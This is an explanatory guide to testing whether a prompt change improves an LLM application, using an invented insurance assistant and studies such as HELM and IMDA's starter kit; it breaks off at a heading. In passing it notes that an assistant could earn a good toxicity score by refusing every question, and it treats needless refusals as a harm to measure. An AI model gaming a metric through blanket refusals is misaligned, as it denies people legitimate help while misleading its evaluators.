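# How to tell whether a change to an LLM application improved its accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness and toxicity

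## Why one score cannot show that a prompt is better

An LLM application is a product built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every user's message. Many applications also search a store of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Filters may block some inputs or outputs, and settings control things like the maximum length of an answer. A team can change any of these parts or replace the model.

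An intervention is any deliberate change to the application whose effect somebody wants to measure, and the baseline is the version it is compared with. As a running example, suppose an insurer has an assistant that answers policyholders' questions from policy documents, states how confident it is in each answer, and recommends which complaints should go to a senior handler. The team has rewritten the system prompt and must decide whether to replace the old one.

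Putting the same questions to both versions and counting the right answers is not enough to show which is better. The assistant's answers can differ from one run to the next even under the same prompt, and the insurer cares about more than the share of right answers.

### Why outputs vary when nothing has changed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token, so the same input should always produce the same output.

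In practice, the same prompt often gives different outputs even at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated at temperature 0, about 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs, as did about 9% with the smaller open model Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. The variation at temperature 0 comes from the hardware and from the way providers batch many users' requests together, both of which slightly alter the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these small changes can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the response may then differ. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that users of hosted models control neither the hardware nor the batching, and that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0 at all.

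A model's answers can change between identical runs without much change in its overall score. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three identical runs of GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% each time, although the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. Other work that *M-GATE* cites found that accuracy varied by a few points between nominally identical runs. It varied most in reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over their long chains of intermediate text. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The insurer's application will therefore probably give the same answers to clear-cut policy questions every time, while its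 answers to borderline ones will vary.

Model updates can also change scores over time. Providers sometimes release them without an explicit new version, as Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. If the team tested the old prompt in March and the new one in May, it may have compared two models without knowing it.

### Five qualities

The second difficulty is that "better" covers several things. Five qualities matter for most applications that talk to the public:

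- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.
- Calibration is the agreement between the confidence an application states and the share of its answers that are right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence should be correct.
- Robustness is how well the application keeps working when users misspell words or phrase the same request differently.
- Fairness is whether the application works equally well for different groups of people and treats like cases alike.
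- Toxicity is how often the application produces abusive, hateful or demeaning text.

One edit can improve some of these properties and worsen others. Suppose the insurer's new prompt tells the assistant to answer directly and avoid hedging. The assistant might get more questions right because it gives up less often, but also state 95% confidence in wrong answers. A test that only counts right answers would measure the gain in accuracy but not the overconfidence.

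### HELM and the case for several metrics

Researchers who compare language models met this problem before application teams did. Until 2022, most benchmarks measured accuracy, while separate datasets measured qualities such as toxicity. A reader could learn that a model answered exam questions well and produced abuse on an unrelated set of prompts, but not how accurate and how toxic it was on the same task.

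Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built its Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) to fill that gap. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language. They aimed to apply seven kinds of metric (rules that turn outputs into a number) to every scenario, and managed 98 of the 112 possible combinations. The seven were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, which announced the project, Bommasani, Liang and Lee explain that measuring all of these in the same scenarios exposes trade-offs and keeps the other qualities from becoming "second-class citizens to accuracy".

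Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models, so a ranking by accuracy alone was often a fair guide to the other two. But there were large exceptions. For example, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, but typos and similar changes to the inputs reduced its accuracy from 72.6% to 38.9%. Calibration had no consistent relation to accuracy. On two multiple-choice tests, higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag and better calibration on OpenBookQA.

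The seven-metric grid that people still cite describes the 2022 version of HELM, and measuring all seven metrics in every scenario proved a lot to keep up. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai et al., 2023) dropped calibration because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities to outside users. It also dropped the robustness and fairness perturbations because those scores, at least in the simple form HELM had used, tracked accuracy so closely. Safety moved to its own leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024), which uses five benchmarks that cover discrimination and false refusals, among other risks. In March 2025 Stanford CRFM introduced HELM Capabilities, which ranks models by their mean score over five scenarios, each scored by accuracy, a rule-based checker or other language models acting as judges. The HELM software still offers metrics for bias, toxicity and efficiency,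 and CRFM keeps leaderboards for particular fields such as medicine and finance. However, under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, no new evaluations have joined the leaderboards since 1 June 2026.

The reason for dropping robustness and fairness makes sense for a leaderboard but is much weaker for an application team. A correlation across 30 models shows that more accurate models also tend to be more robust, but not that a prompt edit that raises one model's accuracy will also raise its robustness. HELM deliberately held the prompting method constant and varied the model, whereas the insurer is keeping the model and changing the prompt. Liang and colleagues also report that the details of prompting could move the same model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%, and Bommasani and colleagues add that the best prompting strategy depended on both the scenario and the model.

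### Commey's prompt ablation

An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to find out which part produces an effect. Commey ran one on prompts, and it comes much closer to the insurer's situation. The models were small open ones, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, in compressed versions that ran on a single desktop computer at temperature 0. Each model faced three tasks of 30 cases:

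- Extraction: pull details such as contact information or invoice fields out of a text and return them as raw JSON, a strict format that other software can read.
- Answers from documents: answer questions from supplied passages and cite them.
- Instruction following: obey constraints such as an exact number of sentences, or refuse where the test called for a refusal.

Commey compared five prompt conditions. Condition A, the baseline, used a task-specific prompt with a minimal system prompt. B added a short wrapper about following instructions. C appended generic rules to the user's prompt. D added the full "improved" system prompt, which resembled what a developer might write after reading a prompting guide. E added general guidance that explicitly preserved each task's requirements, such as returning only JSON or using only the supplied sources. Commey hypothesized that the effects would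 differ by task and did not expect any condition to be best on every task.

Simple code scored each response deterministically, with no human or model judge. It checked, among other things, whether the response parsed as JSON, had the required fields, and contained a citation marker and the expected words. A case passed only if it met every check. The table gives passes out of 30.

| Task | Model | A: baseline | B: wrapper | C: generic rules | D: full improved | E: non-conflicting |
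|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction | Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers from documents | Llama 3 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Answers from documents | Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instruction following | Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instruction following | Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

A developer who tested only extraction would have adopted the full improved prompt, because it raised Llama 3 from 0 passes to 28 and Qwen 2.5 from 4 to 30. When the task was answering from documents, the same prompt lowered Qwen 2.5 from 26 passes to 16. The largest loss came from the generic rules in condition C, under which Qwen 2.5 fell from 26 to 9. Llama 3 rose slightly under the same rules, from 19 to 22, so a developer who tried them on one model would have learned little about their effect on the other.

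A total score can hide losses on one task behind gains on another. Over all 90 cases, Qwen 2.5 passes 50 under the baseline and 48 under the generic rules. A team that tracked only the total would conclude that the rules made almost no difference, when extraction had gained 18 cases and document answers had lost 17. The full improved prompt raises the total from 50 to 65, which looks like a clear success, but ten fewer document answers pass. Adopting that prompt because of its total could be the wrong decision for the insurer, whose assistant exists to answer questions from policy documents.

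The large gain in extraction came mostly from fixing the format. Under the baseline, the models tended to wrap their JSON in markdown or surround it with explanations, and the checker rejected the whole response even if the content was correct. Commey takes this as evidence that a minimal prompt is inadequate for a strict format, which is a narrower claim than that the improved prompt is good. The fall from 26 to 9 also looks less severe when the individual checks are scored separately. Qwen 2.5 went from passing 90.7% of them to passing 51.2%, so many of the failed cases still passed some checks.

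Another weakness of the document task is that it used proxies. A citation marker and a few expected words suggest that an answer is based on its source but do not prove it, and an answer that is faithful to the passage can fail because it lacks the marker. Qwen 2.5 may therefore have lost less in truthfulness than the count suggests, though an application that has to display its sources would still have lost the citations.

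The results are also hard to generalize. Each task had only thirty cases, some of them generated from templates, so they do not represent what real users ask. Each case ran once per condition, so the run-to-run variation is unknown. A drop of 17 cases is hard to attribute to chance, but Llama 3's drop from 19 to 16 under the improved prompt could easily be noise. The baseline prompts were deliberately simple, and carefully tuned ones might have shrunk the gains or reversed some of the differences. One person wrote the tasks, the prompts and the checks. Both models are also far weaker than those behind most commercial products in 2026, and larger models may react less, or differently, to the same additions.

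Despite these caveats, a sensible-looking prompt change can improve one task and worsen another. One well-documented case is enough to show this, and the drop for Qwen 2.5 is large enough to count as one. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in real products. Commey also did not measure calibration, robustness to typos, fairness or toxicity. The trade-offs in the table are between tasks, so each team has to test on its own application whether a new prompt also trades accuracy against, say, fairness.

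The insurer's team therefore has three questions to answer before it replaces the old prompt. The first is what to measure, since a policyholder with a rejected claim and a manager watching costs may want different things from the assistant. The second is whether the measured result really changed, or whether running the old prompt twice would have produced an equally large gap. The third is what the new prompt made worse, which is easy to skip because the team has to check behavior the rewrite was never meant to change.

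## Choosing what to measure for a given use

A team can work out what to measure in six steps: state the decision that the test will inform, list who could be harmed and how, name the quality behind each harm, choose a metric for that quality, set a threshold, and write down what the test leaves out. An insurer that started instead with the metrics its testing software offers would get precise numbers about qualities that may matter little to its policyholders.

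### The decision and the people it affects

The purpose of a test affects every later choice, from the test items to how the team reports the scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to specify that purpose before they develop or run a test.

To decide on the new prompt, the insurer needs to compare two versions of its assistant. If it were still deciding whether to launch an assistant, it would also need to know whether the answers were good enough in absolute terms.

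Who acts on the output also matters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the output but too little when the system acts alone. The insurer's assistant sends its answers to policyholders unchecked, but a member of staff sees each complaint recommendation and can overrule it.

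For the list of harms, the most useful official guide is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and it based this voluntary guide partly on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. The guide covers five risks:

- Hallucination and inaccuracy: output that is wrong or made up.
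- Bias in decision making: recommendations that are systematically unfair to some groups.
- Undesirable content: output that is toxic, illegal or against the organization's policies.
- Data leakage: output that reveals sensitive information.
- Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: inputs that override the application's safety mechanisms.

A team lists the common ways people will use the application, checks which of the five risks arise in each, and judges whether each risk is material. Organizations generally call a risk material if bad output could damage their reputation or get them into legal trouble. IMDA also suggests considering physical and psychological safety and people's life opportunities. A risk is more severe when it falls on vulnerable people, and more likely when nobody reviews the output or there is too much of it to review properly. The insurer's complaint handlers, for example,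 may stop questioning the recommendations after the first few hundred.

CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, did this exercise with guidance from IMDA and Deloitte. It identified a wrong emissions figure as its main risk, and also listed leaks of corporate data and attempts to trick the system into reporting zero emissions. It did not list bias or toxic content, which seems right for software that estimates emissions from bills.

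The insurer needs a longer list because members of the public talk to its assistant. It also has to consider people who never use the assistant but are affected by it, as patients are by a diagnosis app for doctors. For example, a policyholder's complaint may stay with a junior handler because of a recommendation the policyholder never sees.

### From a harm to a metric

Each harm points to a quality the team wants to measure. Measurement researchers call this quality a construct, to distinguish it from the metric used to measure it. For example, accuracy is a construct, and the share of test answers that a reviewer marks as right is one metric for it.

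The network recommends defining each construct precisely, stating what the definition excludes, and measuring the construct's parts separately. Suppose a policyholder asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe, and the assistant replies that it does. The reply is correct but omits the policy's requirement that she report the damage within 30 days. Whether it counts as accurate depends on the definition. IMDA separates precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right, from completeness, the share of the required information that the answer contains. The reply about the pipe has full precision but is incomplete.

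IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first, since users can ask another question. The insurer should be wary of this advice, because a policyholder who has never heard of the deadline has no reason to ask about it.

The metric also has to suit the test data and the organization's priorities. A metric that compares each answer with a reference answer only works if the test data includes reference answers. In hiring, a company that worries about missing good applicants needs a different metric from a company that worries about interviewing weak ones.

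The network warns that automatic scoring creates "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", so a team can end up measuring a convenient proxy instead of what it wanted to know. It advises teams to decide explicitly whether to automate scoring and to check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

### Checking that the metric measures the construct

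Construct validity is the extent to which a metric measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A team can check it by asking whether the metric covers the whole of that quality, whether it tracks what happens in real use, and whether it could rise while that quality gets worse.

To check coverage, the team can list the parts of its definition and look for each one in the test items and scoring rules. Commey's document task, with its citation markers and expected words, would have done poorly on this check. The insurer might also find that the policy documents answer all its test questions, in which case the test would not show what the assistant does when the documents contain no answer. The format of the items matters too. IMDA points out that a test with only multiple-choice questions would give meaningless results for a chatbot that holds free-form conversations.

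A metric reflects real use if the answers that score well also serve people well. The insurer could score a few hundred past answers and see whether the low-scoring ones led to more repeat calls, corrections or overturned claim decisions. Under the network, a test that is related to the construct but does not measure it directly needs this kind of supporting evidence. Outcome data can also mislead, because some of the worst errors never appear in it. For example, a policyholder who is wrongly told she has no cover may never claim or complain.

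A good way to check whether a metric can rise while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse is to write deliberately bad answers and score them. Suppose the correct answer is "Flood damage is covered under your policy" and the assistant replies "Flood damage is not covered under your policy". The reply differs only by the word "not", so it would get nearly full marks on a metric based on shared words. The correct reply "Yes, you can claim for that" would score very low. Similarly, an assistant could get a good toxicity score by refusing every question.

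An application can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. IMDA therefore recommends two levels of testing. Output testing treats the application as a black box and scores what the user would see. Component testing examines parts such as retrieval or filters, either in isolation or by removing one at a time to see what changes. It might show, for instance, that the assistant answered correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents. Its accuracy would then be a poor guide to how it will do on questions the model cannot answer from general knowledge.

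Mistakes in the answer key can distort one metric more than another. Researchers at Princeton University found that grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, distorted calibration more than accuracy. If the key marks a correct and confident solution as wrong, the system looks overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, the systems' scores for predicting their own failures improved in almost every case. A team that plans to measure calibration should therefore check its answer key especially carefully.

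### Setting thresholds

A threshold is the result that a version must reach to pass. IMDA sets no universal threshold, because a medical diagnosis app needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. It tells each organization to choose its own thresholds before testing, which stops people from changing them to suit the results. The organization may revise a threshold afterwards if it can justify the change, for example because it has added a safeguard that catches the errors later.

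IMDA calls absolute thresholds hard gates. For illegal content or high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, it sets the acceptable number of failures in a benchmark at zero. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines a hard gate with a more lenient overall threshold. The default threshold is 95% safe responses, so an agency that ran all 1,600 test prompts could meet it with 80 unsafe responses. But a single failure that could seriously mislead citizens requires investigation whatever the overall score.

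An application can pass a test with zero failures and still fail occasionally in use. If it fails on 0.01% of prompts, a test needs about 92,000 independent prompts to detect a failure with 99.99% confidence. IMDA's estimate of roughly 10,000 for the same failure rate and confidence is far too low, because that many prompts produce one failure on average and none about 37% of the time.

The team can also set a threshold by comparing the application with the people who used to do the job, similar products, the underlying model, or its own previous version. Comparison with the previous version suits the insurer, and IMDA considers it reasonable to expect a new version to be at least as safe as the old one. The drawback is that a new version can pass with the same faults as the old one. If the old prompt already sends too few complaints from some groups to senior handlers, an equally unfair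 new prompt would pass, so the insurer should add an absolute limit for fairness.

### The insurer's plan

The team rewrote the prompt to get more questions right, so accuracy is its target metric. The other metrics are guardrail metrics, which must not worsen by more than a set amount. Statisticians call that amount the non-inferiority margin. The plan below is invented, like the rest of the case.

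| Harm | Construct | Metric | Threshold | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policyholder gets a wrong answer and loses money | Accuracy | Share of answers that are right and complete according to the policy documents | Higher than the old prompt's, by more than chance would explain | Target |
| A policyholder trusts a wrong answer because the assistant sounded sure | Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right | No wider than the old prompt's, within the margin | Guardrail |
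| A policyholder who makes spelling mistakes gets worse answers | Robustness | Loss of accuracy when the same questions contain typos or different wording | No larger than the old prompt's, within the margin | Guardrail |
| A serious complaint stays with a junior handler because of who sent it | Fairness | Changes in the recommendation when only a name or gender changes, and gaps between groups | No worse than the old prompt, within the margin, and below a fixed limit | Guardrail |
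| The assistant insults a policyholder | Toxicity | Share of replies that are abusive or demeaning | No higher than the old prompt's, within the margin; a person reads every case | Guardrail |
| The assistant turns away a harmless question | Needless refusal | Share of harmless questions that it declines | No higher than the old prompt's, within the margin | Guardrail |

The team has to set each margin before it sees any results from the new prompt. A small trial with the old prompt can show what scores are realistic. The margin should then depend on how much harm the insurer will accept. One extra percentage point of needless refusals, for example, means the assistant turns away 100 more people for every 10,000 who ask a harmless question.

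The last step is to record what the plan leaves out and why. The insurer's plan does not measure cost, speed or conversations of several messages. It also does not check whether the assistant catches enough serious complaints overall, because the complaints department already audits that. It leaves out data leakage and adversarial prompts because the security department tests for them once a year.

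That last omission is a mistake, because IMDA lists the system prompt among the components to test for both risks, and the team has rewritten it. Even for risks that a team considers immaterial, IMDA recommends a simple test on a small set of prompts. The insurer should ask the security department to repeat its checks with the new prompt.

### Two applications that need different metrics

A creative-writing tool would need a very different table. IMDA notes that hallucination does little harm in a poetry app. Most requests for a story have no right answer against which to measure accuracy or calibration. Consistency may even be a fault, because a writer who asks for a second poem wants a different one.

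Toxicity still matters for such a tool, but it is harder to define. A convincing villain may have to threaten people, and a metric that counts offensive words would penalize good fiction. The team would need to distinguish abuse aimed at the user from abuse between characters. If writers complain that the tool refuses dark themes, needless refusal could become the target metric instead of a guardrail. The fairness risk also changes. The tool makes no recommendations about real people, but it may keep giving its characters stereotyped roles, and IMDA classifies stereotypes as undesirable content rather than bias in decision making.

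IMDA gives the example of an internal medical chatbot that summarizes patients' histories and advises on triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and of what kind). A summary can leave out an important condition or invent one, so completeness matters as much as precision. The chatbot can also give wrong triage advice, or systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups. IMDA considers data leakage and adversarial prompts less of a concern because only staff use the chatbot.

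Counting every error equally would be a poor way to measure an application that doctors use. The Princeton researchers argue that rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than frequent harmless ones, and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. A clinical team could reject any change that exceeds a set limit on dangerous advice, and try to improve overall accuracy within that limit. Calibration also deserves a strict threshold, because doctors can use reliable confidence estimates to decide which answers to check. Refusals need care too, because declining to discuss a lethal dose might be sensible in a public chatbot but could harm a patient whose doctor is treating an overdose.

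### How the official guidance differs

IMDA's guide fits the insurer's situation best, because it is about whole applications and gives advice on both risks and thresholds. However, it doesn't cover everything in the insurer's table. Calibration is not one of its five risks, and robustness is included mainly as something to build into the tests for other risks. IMDA also doesn't recommend a ready-made benchmark for bias in decision making, because each use has its own definition of fairness.

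NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists organizations that deploy AI among the intended readers. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. It focuses on model capabilities, but NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. The document still appears to be a draft, since the network's guidance from July links to the draft version and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December.

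The network's first best-practice guidance builds on AI 800-2, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is useful for defining constructs and checking validity, but it is intended for outside evaluators who run existing tests of model capabilities. It does not cover how to build new tests, interpret results, measure a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, or test refusals. The insurer needs all of these, so it can use the guidance's reasoning about constructs but will need other sources for much of the rest.

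In August, NIST published a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own objectives. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. NIST intends the framework to work for many kinds of AI, not only language models, and to help organizations assess real-world impact. That makes it more flexible than AI 800-2 but less specific about which metrics an insurer should choose. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

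The Princeton researchers mainly criticize AI 800-2 for treating reliability as optional. They want NIST to list four properties alongside capability: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, a system's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. They also ask for repeated runs of every task, tests with reworded instructions, and a comparison of stated confidence with actual results.

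Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and are promoting a framework of their own. They also tested agents, which can fail in more ways than an assistant that only answers questions. But they found no guidance in NIST's draft on collecting a system's stated confidence and checking it against the results, and this point applies directly to the insurer, whose assistant states its confidence in every answer.

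## Building the test set and a fair baseline

To use its six metrics, the insurer needs test questions and an old version to compare with. A poor choice of either can make a useless prompt look like an improvement.

### Where test items come from

Production logs are a good place to start because they contain real questions from policyholders. But they include few questions from people who gave up on the assistant and phoned instead, and none about a policy that goes on sale next month. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) adds that privacy rules may limit the use of user data and that feedback over-represents bad experiences. This bias can distort the comparison. If the team collects questions because the old prompt got them wrong, the old prompt will score near zero on them and almost any new prompt will look better.

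Experts such as claims handlers can write both the questions and the right answers, and they notice when an answer leaves out a deadline. But their time is expensive, and they use technical terms that users don't, such as "escape of water" where a policyholder writes "my kitchen is flooded".

The team can also write edge cases, such as a policy that lapsed yesterday or a question the documents don't answer. These can test for failures that don't appear in the logs, but only ones that somebody thought of.

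A language model can write hundreds of questions from the policy documents in an afternoon. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared such questions with human ones on four document collections. The generated questions were easier and mostly more specific and technical, while real users' questions were often vague. Retrieval settings ranked in a similar order on both kinds of question, but the language model with the best answers often differed.

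The insurer is changing how the assistant answers, not how it searches, so its case looks more like the one where generated questions failed. One suspected cause of that failure is that the questions were written in a style that favors some models, which should matter less when both prompts use the same model. Still, the team would do better to use generated questions for early drafts and base the final comparison on logged questions with answers that experts have checked.

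### Sampling rare questions and reweighting

If difficult questions make up 10% of traffic, a random sample of 200 logged questions will contain only about 20 of them. To get more, the team can divide the questions into strata (groups that share a feature such as topic or difficulty) and take extra questions from the rare ones. It then has to correct the overall score by weighting each stratum's score by its share of real traffic.

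Suppose the insurer did this in a small pilot with an early draft of the new prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Questions | Share of traffic | Items tested | Old prompt | Early draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 100 | 90% right | 86% right |
| Difficult | 10% | 100 | 50% right | 60% right |
| Unweighted average | | 200 | 70% | 73% |
| Average weighted by traffic | | | 86% | 83.4% |

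The unweighted average rises by 3 points, but in real use the draft would give 2.6 more wrong answers per 100 questions, because it does worse on the questions people ask most (0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 60 = 83.4).

The team should still report the strata separately, because traffic shares don't reflect how much harm a wrong answer does. It should also include enough routine items, because one extra right answer among them moves the weighted average by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for a difficult item, so a few lucky answers can noticeably raise the average. Invented edge cases have no traffic share and belong in a separate score. The weights also go out of date. After a storm, for example, questions about flooding may rise from 2% of traffic to 20%.

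### What has to stay the same

Both versions should answer the same items under the same conditions, apart from the change the team wants to test:

- **Model and settings.** The team should rerun the old prompt alongside the new one instead of reusing its scores from March, in case the provider has updated the model since. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It recommends recording the provider along with the model version, the settings and the version of the test code.
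- **Retrieved documents.** The team can save the passages found for each question and give both prompts the same ones. If the new prompt also changes the search query, however, different passages are part of its effect, and a test of the whole application should let them differ.
- **Output parser.** This is the code that pulls the answer and the stated confidence out of a reply. In a study of code generation, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, found that mishandling one kind of line-break character in JSON replies could push pass rates almost to zero. A parser written for the old prompt's format could do the same to the new prompt, so the team should check that it reads both.
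- **Scorer.** The same rubric and the same judge, human or model, should score both versions.

### Separating two changes

Suppose earlier in the year the insurer's team had made two changes at once. It told the assistant to quote the relevant clause, and it raised the number of retrieved passages from five to ten. Accuracy rose by 7 points. The team could not have known which change had caused the gain, or whether one of them had made the assistant worse.

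A 2-by-2 design tests all four combinations. These figures are also invented.

| | Five passages | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to quote | 76% | 74% |
| Instruction to quote | 77% | 83% |

The instruction alone raises the score by 1 point, and the extra passages alone lower it by 2. If these effects added up, the two changes together would score 75%. They score 83%, so the interaction is 8 points. Perhaps the extra passages distract the model unless it has to find the exact clause. A team that tried one change at a time would have rejected the extra passages and missed most of the gain.

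*RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) reports an interaction like this in a real application that answers questions from documents. Across 96 configurations, neither the prompt that generated variants of the search query nor the retrieval method had a significant effect alone, but their interaction did.

Combining prompt changes can also hurt performance. Jadhav and colleagues varied the output format, the persona given to the model and the urgency of the request, with three levels of each, and tested all 27 resulting prompts on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models. For GPT-4o-mini, the combination of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency scored 12.2 points lower than expected from their separate effects. That was the largest of 40 such comparisons, so it is probably exaggerated by chance. But both GPT-4o models showed consistent shortfalls, while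 the GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect.

This kind of grid, which statisticians call a factorial design, takes a lot of testing. Five changes with two options each make 32 versions, and an interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four scores. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) describes a way to reduce the computation by screening the combinations on a subset of the data, then accepting only the effects that reappear at full scale and on held-out models and data.

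If the insurer only has to decide whether to release the whole package, it can compare the old package with the new one and skip the grid. It does need the grid if it wants to know which parts to keep.

### Giving the baseline the same effort

If a team spends two weeks refining a new prompt and five minutes on the old one, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Across six models and seven benchmarks, HELM's plain prompts averaged 60.5%, simply having the model reason step by step gave 66.2%, and prompts from automatic optimizers averaged 66.3%. The optimizers therefore gained 5.8 points over the plain prompts but only 0.1 over step-by-step reasoning.

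The same applies when a team compares models. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts separately for five models on eight datasets, five of them from the software company SAP's own business tasks. The models' ranking after tuning was only weakly related to their ranking before it. Each prompt was tuned only once, so some of the change in ranking may be noise, but it is still unfair to judge a model using a prompt written for another one.

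A fair baseline also needs a comparable computing budget. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied methods that automatically rewrite an agent's prompts, tools and control code. On a set of command-line tasks, the rewritten set-ups averaged 67.4% when the agents had no test results to learn from. With a comparable budget, the original set-up averaged 72.3% when it made five attempts and the model picked the best. Rewriting did do better on long games. If the insurer's new prompt makes the model reason for three times as long, the team should also test the old prompt with that allowance.

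The live version is still the right baseline for deciding whether to release. If the new prompt beats the one policyholders use today, they benefit, even if the two prompts received unequal effort. Comparing the new prompt with a tuned version of the old one helps show whether the rewrite was necessary, or whether adding two sentences to the old prompt would have achieved the same improvement with less risk to the other metrics.

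### Why the best of 20 prompts looks too good

Suppose the team writes 20 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 200 items. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is about 85%. The team would therefore report a gain of about 5 points from a prompt that is no better than the others.

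In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same items and tend to get the same ones right. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the expected top score would be about 84%. Adding items also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this bias can arise whenever somebody compares several options on one labeled dataset and reports the best score from that data, even if nobody trained a model on the test items. It can also arise without any dishonesty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most of the embedding models it examined, which turn text into numbers for search, had published scores above the median score across plausible prompts. Their developers may just have reported the prompt that worked best.

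Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much reusing a test set many times inflates scores. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then tested the resulting instructions on 600 other items. With 16 items in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

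On a set of bank customers' queries, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which could be chance. The models were small and 16 items is very few, so the insurer shouldn't expect gaps of 20 points. Even so, a team that checks every edit against the same few dozen favorite questions is following much the same process by hand.

Smaller gaps can still reverse a decision. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on math and law questions and found that the top-scoring prompt's result was on average about 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference value. In some cases, that gap made a tuned prompt look better than the default when it was actually worse.

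A team can estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with their starting prompt, scoring each by its lowest accuracy across eight identity groups. The best prompt gained 1.9 points. They then resampled the test items 4,000 times, subtracting each prompt's observed gain so that none had a real advantage, and recorded the largest gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's actual gain. The calculation needs only saved answers, so the team doesn't have to run the model again.

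### Held-out sets and when to renew them

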